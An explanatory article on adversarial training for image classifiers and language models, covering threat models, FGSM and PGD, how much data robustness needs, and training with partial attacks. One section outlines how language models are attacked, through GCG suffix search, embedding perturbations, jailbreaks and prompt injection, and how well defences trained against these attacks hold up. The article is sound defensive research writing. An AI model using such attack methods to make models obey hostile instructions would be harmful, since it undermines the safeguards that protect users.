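# Adversarial training as a defence: how much adversarial data it needs and whether a little fine-tuning helps

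## What adversarial training does, and what “how much data” can mean

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers alter training inputs in ways that cause the model to make mistakes, then train it on the altered inputs paired with the correct answers. The method was first developed mainly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Developers now also use it on language models, where the mistake is giving a harmful answer or obeying an attacker's instruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists adversarial training as one of three families of defence that have withstood strong attacks. It usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs to some extent and requires a good deal of extra computation.

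The question of how much adversarial data the method needs is ambiguous, because "how much data" can mean any of four quantities. Telling them apart requires understanding the training procedure.

### Adversarial examples and the limits on an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, illustrate this with a photograph of a pig. After the attacker adds a faint layer of computed noise, a person still sees the same pig, while the classifier labels it an airliner. The attack happens after training has finished, on an input that the model is about to read. (Corrupting the training data is a separate kind of attack, known as poisoning, with its own defences.)

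An attacker with no limits on what they could change could paste a picture of an airliner over the pig, and "airliner" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model. NIST separates white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and read the model's outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical in real life, but researchers still test against white-box attacks to see how a defence fares in the worst case.

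A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 values, one for each pixel and colour, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The most common rule for limiting an attack caps the change to any single value at a perturbation size, epsilon. With an epsilon of 8/255, the attacker may move every value up or down by as much as 8 levels at the same time. The images within reach form a box around the original, called an epsilon ball (strictly, a ball in the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any value). Other rules give differently shaped balls. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, also lists L2, the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0, the number of values that change.

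Epsilon has to be small enough that the altered image still has the same correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half of the full range can turn any picture uniformly grey. No classifier could then tell what the original picture showed, so a paper that reports good accuracy at such an epsilon has probably used a weak attack.

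### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can overturn a decision. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses a class by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose it has 1,000 weights, each of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and gives an input a score of 0.5. An attacker may move each input value by 0.1. They lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each move takes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 off the score. A thousand moves take off 1.0, so the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier switches to the other class.

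In general, the most that an attacker can shift the score is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \Big|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\Big| = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight and $\delta_i$ is the change to the matching input value. In the example, the sum of absolute weights is 10, so the shift is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The shift grows with the number of inputs even when epsilon stays fixed. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, an epsilon of 0.001 would cause the same shift.

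The attack depends on the direction of each move. If the attacker chose each move up or down by tossing a coin, most of the moves would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.03, far too little to flip the decision.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tried it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on attacked ones, at an epsilon of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. That claim is less secure. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it and reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of a network, with significantly more bends along the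 attack's direction than along a random one. The linear example still shows how small changes accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

In the linear case, the worst possible shift is known exactly, so adversarial training amounts to subtracting 1.0 from the score for the correct class before computing the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). An input that scored 0.5, and was classified correctly before, now counts as a mistake. Training can fix this by raising the score above 1.0 or by shrinking the sum of the absolute weights, which reduces how far the attacker can shift the score.

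### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for model parameters that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues put the adversarial version in one formula, which has become the standard statement of the method:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The parameters are $\theta$, $x$ is an input from the data $D$, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the alteration, $S$ is the set of alterations that the threat model allows, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the average loss low even under those alterations. If the loss fell close to zero, no allowed alteration would fool the model on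 such data. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so an attack may find a bad input when a worse one exists.

In practice the developer alternates between the two problems, one batch of inputs at a time:

1. Hold the parameters fixed and attack every input in the batch, staying within epsilon.
2. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, with their original correct labels.
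3. Update the parameters to reduce that loss, then move on to the next batch.

The developer attacks each input again on every pass through the data, because the model has changed since the last pass. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies updating the model on the altered inputs as if they were ordinary ones. Deep networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

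What remains open is which attack to run in the first step. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, which direction of change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the direction and moves every value by the full epsilon:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

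This takes one extra gradient computation, and on the linear classifier it gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that weighted clean and attacked images equally. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error rate at 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another.

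The 17.9% should be read with caution because it measures resistance to the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Examples computed against the original network fooled the trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed against the trained network itself. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it, so the one-step attack probably missed some examples that would have fooled the trained network. Mądry and colleagues later confirmed the weakness. At larger values of epsilon, their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and showed no resistance to a stronger attack.

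That stronger attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes several small steps in place of one large one, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back to the edge of the box whenever a step leaves it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the point back into the box. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the box and took 7 steps of 2 levels each, with an epsilon of 8. Each batch therefore needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the update, while ordinary training needs one. This is consistent with the estimate in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) that PGD training takes about 8 to 10 times as much computation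 as ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD is a good enough stand-in for the true worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Jeddi and colleagues go further and speak of "certified robustness". The experiments do not support that because, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot rule out a worse input that PGD never reaches.

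### Reading the results

Image classifiers are measured on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under a stated attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. The same adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A robust accuracy therefore means very little without a named attack and epsilon. Even when measured carefully, it is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack might lower it. For this reason, evaluators of image models now often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks.

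The same experiments show why adversarial examples become less useful as a model trains. Mądry and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network on PGD examples computed against an ordinarily trained copy. It classified 86.0% of them correctly, only slightly below its accuracy on clean images. A developer who trained only on a file of adversarial examples prepared from the starting model would soon be using inputs that the model already handles, and none that target its new weak points. The number of examples in such a file is therefore a poor guide to how much robustness it can provide.

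### From pixels to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed slightly, so a small step along the gradient does not produce valid text. Distance is also hard to define for text, because prompts with the same meaning can look completely different. NIST describes chatbots that refused a request containing a forbidden word in plain English but answered when the word was drawn with typed characters. Threat models for text often specify what the attacker may do, such as adding ten tokens to the end of a prompt, instead of setting an epsilon.

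*MixAT* (2025) describes three ways to attack a language model. An attacker can rephrase the whole prompt. They can search for individual tokens that push the model towards a harmful answer. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) does this by using gradients to choose promising substitutions in a string at the end of the prompt. Or they can alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model converts tokens into before processing them. Embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can again take gradient steps within an epsilon ball, although an ordinary user could not type the result.

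Embedding attacks are attractive for training because they take less computation than searching over tokens at every step. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe the difference as orders of magnitude and report that the resulting robustness can carry over to attacks in real text. Their method adds a second loss on ordinary data to keep the model useful. It is less clear why the robustness carries over. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, but for linear transformers, which are much simpler than the models people use. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the computation needed for token search as the reason for working with embeddings.

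What counts as an error changes too. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model produce what it was trained to refuse, and it succeeds when the model gives the harmful answer. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and it succeeds when the model follows it against the user's wishes. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. When answers are open-ended, someone has to judge whether the attack succeeded. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge.

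Howe and colleagues count only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, so their attack success rate is not 100% minus robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the network got 54.2% of all images wrong under 20-step PGD, but it got 12.7% wrong without any attack. If those images stay wrong under attack, PGD overturned 41.5 of every 87.3 correct answers, a success rate of about 48%. Comparing rates from two papers therefore requires checking which inputs each paper counted.

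### Four quantities behind one question

“How much adversarial data” can refer to any of the following:

- The number of distinct training inputs, meaning the different images or prompts from which the developer starts. Attacking one photograph a hundred times gives a hundred adversarial examples of one photograph. Xiong and colleagues conclude from the 77 papers in their survey that a model which is both accurate and robust needs more distinct inputs than one which is only accurate. (The number needed to reach a given level of performance is the sample complexity.)
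- The share of those inputs that the developer attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images only. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight.
- The number of training passes and attack steps, which is really a measure of computation. Adversarial fine-tuning, a short second phase of adversarial training on a model that has already been trained, mainly saves on this.
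- The number of kinds of attack that the examples cover. A million examples from one attack at one epsilon still represent a single kind.

A run can be large on one of these measures and small on another. Suppose that training in the CIFAR-10 set-up of Mądry and colleagues makes 100 passes through the 50,000 training images. The attack then takes 35 million gradient steps to produce 5 million adversarial examples, and 100% of the inputs are attacked. But all 5 million examples come from the same 50,000 photographs and use one kind of attack, which changes each colour value by at most 8 levels. The run could accurately be described as using either 5 million adversarial examples or 50,000 images.

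Howe and colleagues used far less adversarial data. Their classifiers were language models already fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of a task such as recognising spam. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers used GCG to attack 200 texts against the current version of the model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. Five rounds, with at most 1,000 attacked texts in total, cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. That is a large reduction for so few attacked texts, though choosing between two labels is much simpler than open conversation. The training was also as narrow as the training on photographs. GCG always added its ten tokens at the end of the text, and the trained classifiers also resisted a weaker attack that did the same. When the researchers let GCG put its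 tokens at the beginning instead, no size of model resisted reliably.

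## How many training inputs robustness requires

The number of extra training inputs needed for robustness depends on the data. Theorists have described some kinds of data for which robustness requires no extra examples and others for which it would require more than anyone could collect. Photographs fall between these extremes. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are enough to train an accurate classifier but not a very robust one, and researchers have added millions of computer-generated images to get robust accuracy above 70%.

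### One example can be enough for accuracy but not for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved the best-known theoretical result, using artificial data with two classes. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad y \in \{+1, -1\}$$

Here $y$ is the class, $\theta$ is a hidden vector whose entries are about 1 in size, and $g$ is random noise drawn separately for each entry of each example. The size of the noise, $\sigma$, grows with the dimension $d$ as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to work out $\theta$ from $n$ labelled examples.

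Suppose $d$ is 100 million and $\sigma$ is 10, so the noise in any one number is ten times as large as the signal. A single example from class +1 still makes a good classifier if the learner uses its numbers directly as weights. When this classifier scores a new input from the same class, the hidden vector adds about 100 million to the score, because 100 million small products all have the same sign. The noise products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about 1 million, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

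An attacker can shift a linear score by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 8, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 allows a shift of about 200 million, twice the signal. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 10 to 1. The largest possible shift then falls to about 29 million, which is below the signal, so the classifier withstands the attack. In general, the noise in each averaged weight is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ in this model.

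No learning algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, the expected robust accuracy of any classifier is at most slightly above one half, which a classifier could get by always giving the same answer. A few noisy examples justify only a small estimate of each entry of $\theta$. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from the input, and the two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those $n$ examples. The attacker can use the same change for every input in a class, so it doesn't need to know which model the learner trained.

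### What the square root means for a real image

According to the paper's simplified bound, $64\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are sufficient for 99% robust accuracy when epsilon is between about 0.034 and 0.25. Below 0.034, one example is enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, and the bound comes to about 222 examples at an epsilon of 0.25 and about 35 at an epsilon of 0.1. The theorem doesn't support the conclusion that robustness takes 55 times as many images.

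These epsilons are measured on the scale of the entries of $\theta$, not the brightness range of a pixel. Using the usual 8/255, or 0.031, without accounting for this difference would give a requirement of one training image.

The constants are also loose. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the simplified bound only allows noise of up to about 0.23, less than a quarter of the signal in each number. At that noise level, the more exact theorem behind it gives one example as sufficient even at an epsilon of 0.25. The lower bound, with its published constants, is far less than one example, so the result doesn't guarantee any gap at this size. It does show that, once inputs are large enough, quadrupling the number of values roughly doubles the examples needed, and doubling epsilon quadruples them.

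Schmidt and colleagues are cautious about applying this to photographs, because real images may be less noisy than the data in their model. A learning method that starts with useful assumptions about what the classes look like would also need fewer examples than one that has to work for almost any $\theta$.

### Data for which robustness is cheap

The need for extra training inputs can disappear if the data have the right structure. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, every value is either +1 or −1, like a black or white pixel. Each class has a hidden template, and each value in an input matches its class's template with probability $1/2 + \tau$. For inputs of 784 values, the size of an MNIST digit, a $\tau$ of about 0.23 is enough for a learner to reach 99% accuracy from one example.

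A linear classifier again needs a number of examples that grows roughly as the square root of $d$ to become robust. But a classifier can first round each value to +1 or −1, whichever is closer. As long as epsilon is below 1, rounding undoes the attacker's changes, and one example is again enough. Linear classifiers cannot do this because rounding is not a linear operation.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested thresholding on real digits. With a fixed thresholding layer as its first layer, an MNIST network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At an epsilon of 0.1, this change alone brought the network close to the best published robustness. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread over the whole range, the thresholding layer made no significant difference. A defence that needs little data on MNIST may therefore be exploiting the fact that the images are nearly black and white.

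They also trained networks with PGD on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because it is large enough for accuracy to level off. Clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

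### Useful details that are too faint to rely on

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows that the gap in training data between robust and ordinary classification can be far larger than a square root. In its construction, all but one of the values in an input are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last value is tiny, but its sign always gives the correct label, so an ordinary classifier can be right every time by using that value alone. An attacker can set it to zero with a very small change, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, the label for one combination of values gives no information about the labels for others.

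The number of combinations doubles with each added value. With inputs of only 30 values, any learning algorithm trained on 8 million examples would have a robust accuracy below 51% on average, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. This is a worst case, because real labels are not arbitrary functions of the pixels.

Photographs do share one feature with the construction. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in the data ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained one ordinary network and one robust network on different subsets of the components:

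| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and all after the first 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The 2,560 weakest components account for only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them classifies 85% of test images correctly. A robust network trained on the same components does no better than guessing among ten classes, because a small attack can overwrite them. Robust training has to rely on the stronger components, and the strongest 16 don't contain enough information about the class. This helps to explain why robustness needs more data, since an attacker can erase the information that is easiest to learn from.

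The robust networks in these experiments were 1-Lipschitz networks, trained without adversarial training. Their design prevents the output from changing by more than the input does, which makes it possible to prove, or certify, that no attack within epsilon can change a given answer. Epsilon here was a Euclidean distance of 36/255. The percentages therefore aren't comparable with AutoAttack results at 8/255, though the point about faint components should apply to any robust classifier.

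### Why more passes over the same images do not replace new ones

Adversarial training makes fresh adversarial examples on every pass, but the gap between training and test results shows that these don't serve as a supply of new data. A CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained with PGD classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its clean accuracy on test images was about 87%. (The paper prints this figure as an error rate, which must be a slip.) On MNIST, by contrast, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to its value on the training images.

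With enough passes over 50,000 training photographs, a large network can learn to classify every allowed perturbation of them correctly. It can still have learned little about the perturbations of a photograph it has never seen, and only training on more photographs can fill that gap.

Rice, Wong and Kolter observed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that continuing to train until the adversarial loss on the training set is as low as possible can reduce robust accuracy on new images, a problem known as robust overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer measures robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeps the version that scored best. This preserves robustness that further training would have lost, but doesn't make up for a shortage of training data.

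Prach and Lampert tested the effects of data and computation separately. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over smaller subsets so that every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the number of images added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. When they kept the images fixed and increased the number of passes, accuracy rose by much less and then levelled off. They also showed that their networks were large enough to fit the available training data robustly. The networks did so after 3,000 passes without the usual random crops and flips, but they did much worse on test images.

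The gain of 5 points per doubling can't continue indefinitely. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the curve is almost flat when there are few images, and on MNIST it flattens near the top. Prach and Lampert offer an intuition, not a proof, for the steady rise in the middle. Suppose a classifier's answer on a test image depends mainly on the few training images most similar to it. The chance that the $n$th training image is among those few is proportional to $1/n$, so the sum of these chances grows with the logarithm of $n$. Every doubling then helps by about the same amount.

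### What extra images have bought

If the shortage is of images and not of labels, developers can get more training data cheaply. Carmon and colleagues (2019) were among the researchers who tried unlabelled images. The method, called robust self-training, has two stages. An ordinary classifier first guesses a label for each unlabelled image, and a second classifier then trains adversarially on the images with those guessed labels. This works because ordinary accuracy needs less data. A classifier that an attacker could easily fool can still label unattacked images fairly accurately. (Researchers also use the method to recover lost clean accuracy.)

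Later, Gowal and colleagues (2021) replaced collected images with generated ones, and Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that better generators give more robust classifiers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8/255.

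Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure how much data, model size and image quality each contribute. They carried out 238 training runs, using networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters and up to 100 million generated images for the runs behind their main estimates. In those runs the network saw nearly every image only once, which avoids the problem of repeated passes. They scored the images by FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. The simplest, for images of perfect quality, is:

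$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. For imperfect images, $B$ and $E$ are allowed to vary with FID.

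The fitted formulas suggest that a developer with good generated images and ten times as much computation should make the network about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst images in the study, the figures are about 5.4 and 1.9, because poor images stop being useful sooner.

By these estimates, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, with the same total computation, and reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Their best network had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, which was the highest published on this test when the result appeared in 2024.

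That network trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, with one real image mixed in for every seven generated ones. Even with a dataset thousands of times larger than CIFAR-10, more than a quarter of test images remained open to attack. The improvement over the 47% of 2018 did not come from the extra data alone, because the later networks were much larger and the training method had also changed.

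Prach and Lampert found the same pattern when they added up to 1 million of the images that Wang and colleagues had generated. Certified robust accuracy kept rising beyond the level possible with CIFAR-10 alone, but for a network of fixed size the gains eventually shrank. Prach and Lampert suggest that the lower quality of generated images may be part of the reason.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

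Bartoldson and colleagues extend their formulas to unlimited data and computation, and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 of the fastest processors then available busy for 3,000 years. Their best network needed a little over $10^{21}$. They conclude that progress depends on better training methods and network designs, since scaling up the existing ones is impractical.

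They also investigated why the predicted ceiling was below 100%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these images. The people classified about 64% of them correctly. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

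Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the human and GPT-4 answers matched the label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. So even an epsilon of 8/255 can change what a small, blurry picture shows when the attack targets a robust network. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

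The close match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The first is an extrapolation from networks that score in the low 70s at best. The second comes from three people who work on the subject, and it assumes they would make no mistakes on the images they weren't shown. They also misclassified some of the 2,629 images before any attack, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Still, whatever the exact ceiling is, invalid images in the test account for part of the gap between 73.71% and 100%, and more training data cannot close that part.

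Every network in the study also used the same basic design, WideResNet, and CIFAR-10 was the only dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues say that other designs and larger images, like ImageNet's, need separate tests. A developer working with ImageNet-sized photographs can't use these curves to work out how many training images they need.

### When too little data makes adversarial training harmful

In all the experiments above, too little data made adversarial training less effective, but it still resisted attacks better than ordinary training. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) describes cases in which it is worse. These involve what the paper calls directed attacks, which use all of the permitted change to remove information about the class. Examples include covering part of an object, blurring a moving bird or putting it in shadow. A person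 can see the change but can still tell what the picture shows.

Their proof uses a linear classifier and inputs of $d$ values. The first value is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, so it gives the label exactly. The other values are random noise. The attacker may change only the first value, and by less than $r/2$, so its sign still gives the label. The best classifier uses only the first value, and no permitted attack can fool it.

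With fewer examples than dimensions, however, a learner can also separate the training examples using the noise, because a few random points in a space of many dimensions are far apart. The training method looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Adversarial training moves every example's first value closer to zero before looking for that boundary. The first value then separates the classes less widely, while the noise separates them as well as before. The resulting weights are in the proportion

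$$(r - 2\epsilon) \;:\; 2\tilde{\gamma}$$

where the left side is the weight on the first value, the right side is the total weight on the noise, and $\tilde{\gamma}$ depends on how well the noise happens to separate the training examples. If $r$ is 12 and epsilon is 4.5, adversarial training reduces the left side from 12 to 3 and leaves the right side unchanged. The classifier now pays a quarter as much attention, relative to the noise, to the only value that matters.

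This makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in the first value, as the developer wanted, but it also causes more mistakes on unattacked inputs. Robust error includes both kinds of failure, and in this model the mistakes on unattacked inputs increase faster than the failures caused by attacks decrease. Clarysse and colleagues prove that with fewer than $d-1$ examples, robust error rises steadily with the epsilon used in training, so the best choice is an epsilon of zero, which is ordinary training.

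Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect with photographs. They cut out pictures of water birds and land birds, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained networks to tell the two kinds apart. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they could learn the task from very few pictures. One attack changed the bird's brightness, and another blurred it. With 20 training images, adversarial training against either attack raised robust error compared with ordinary training. With 50 images, adversarial training against blur lowered it.

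The networks trained on 20 images were slightly less sensitive to the attack, but they made many more ordinary mistakes, as the theory predicts. Early stopping did not remove the problem. Using a weaker attack during training reduced it, contrary to the usual advice. In the preprint of the same paper, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) also report the effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attacker could cover a 2-by-2-pixel patch with a black mask. Adversarial training again became the better choice once there were enough images.

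Clarysse and colleagues did not find this harm with the usual attacks, which are limited to a small epsilon in the L-infinity or L2 distance. Against those, adversarial training improved robust accuracy even on small samples. Such attacks mostly exploit faint details that a robust classifier can learn to ignore, so training against them doesn't force the classifier to stop using its best evidence. A developer with a small dataset therefore has most reason for caution when the expected attack covers, blurs or darkens the object. The simplest precaution is to train an ordinary model on the same images and run the same attack on both models, because a low robust accuracy alone doesn't show that adversarial training lowered it.

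## How many of the training inputs need to be attacked

Standard adversarial training attacks every training image on every pass through the data. Attacking only half of the images can give almost the same robust accuracy, as long as the network still trains on the unattacked half.

### Robustness spreads to classes that nobody attacked

The most thorough evidence comes from Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*. They divided each training set into two parts before adversarial training began. They attacked the images in part A on every pass and never attacked those in part B, and the network trained on both:

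$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, w_A \mathbf{1}_A(x) \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+\; w_B \mathbf{1}_B(x)\, L(\theta, x, y) \Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_A(x)$ is 1 for an image in part A and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_B(x)$ is defined the same way for part B, so each image contributes to only one term. The weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are both 1 unless stated otherwise. The training attack was 7-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and the test was AutoAttack with the same limit. The percentages therefore aren't comparable with results at 8/255.

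In one set of runs, part A was a single class. When the researchers attacked only the cat images in training, the network had a robust accuracy of 37.8% on the other nine classes, compared with 17.1% when they attacked only the cars. An ordinarily trained network scored practically zero, and a network trained on attacked images of every class scored about 72% on the nine classes other than cats. Attacking only the cats therefore gave the other classes about half the protection they got from attacking every class.

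The protection was uneven, and similar-looking classes didn't always protect each other best. Attacking cat images during training gave trucks a robust accuracy of 53%, while attacking car images gave them only 35%, even though cars look far more like trucks. In general, attacking the classes that are hardest for an ordinary network to tell apart, mostly animals, protected the other classes best. But attacking cat images left deer with a robust accuracy of 16%, compared with 60% after full adversarial training. If a developer leaves whole classes unattacked, some of them will probably be vulnerable.

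The attacked class always did better than under full adversarial training (50% against 41% for cats). This comparison may overstate the benefit, because if every attacked image in training is a cat, the network can learn to answer "cat" whenever an image looks altered.

Losch and colleagues also added an eleventh class of 2,500 rodent pictures to CIFAR-10 and attacked only those pictures. These were less than 5% of the training set, yet robust accuracy on the ten original classes reached 33.3%.

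### Half the images are nearly enough

Choosing individual images from all classes works better than choosing whole classes. Losch and colleagues ranked the images by entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over several classes and low when it is sure of one. They took the entropy from an ordinarily trained network, averaged over its training, and attacked the images with the highest entropy first:

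| Share of CIFAR-10 training images attacked | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| 80% | 68.7% | 89.4% |
| 100% | 69.0% | 89.2% |

Attacking 5,000 of the 50,000 training images gave three quarters of the robust accuracy gained by attacking all of them. Raising the number from 25,000 to 50,000 added only 2.7 percentage points. Robust accuracy followed a similar curve on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

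The results also looked similar under the more common L-infinity limit of 8/255, with one exception. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacking only the hardest 10% of training images produced networks with 0% robust accuracy. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The problem didn't occur when a random 10% or the easiest 10% were attacked.

A smaller share can be enough if the developer wants to reuse the network for a different task. Losch and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, replaced the final layer with a small classifier for CIFAR-10, and then trained only that classifier, without attacks. Attacking 30% of the CIFAR-100 images gave robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to that from attacking all of them. Losch and colleagues describe this result as recovering the baseline in their abstract, but as 90% of the full robustness in their conclusion.

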